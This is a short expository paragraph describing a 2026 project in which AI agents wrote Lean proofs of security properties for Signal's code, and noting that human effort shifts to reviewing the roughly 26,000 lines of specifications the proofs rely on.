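As proofs become easier to produce, people spend more of their effort reading specifications. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and Lean's kernel checked every proof against the approved version. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read. But the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, and a mistake there could make a proved property mean something other than what was intended.
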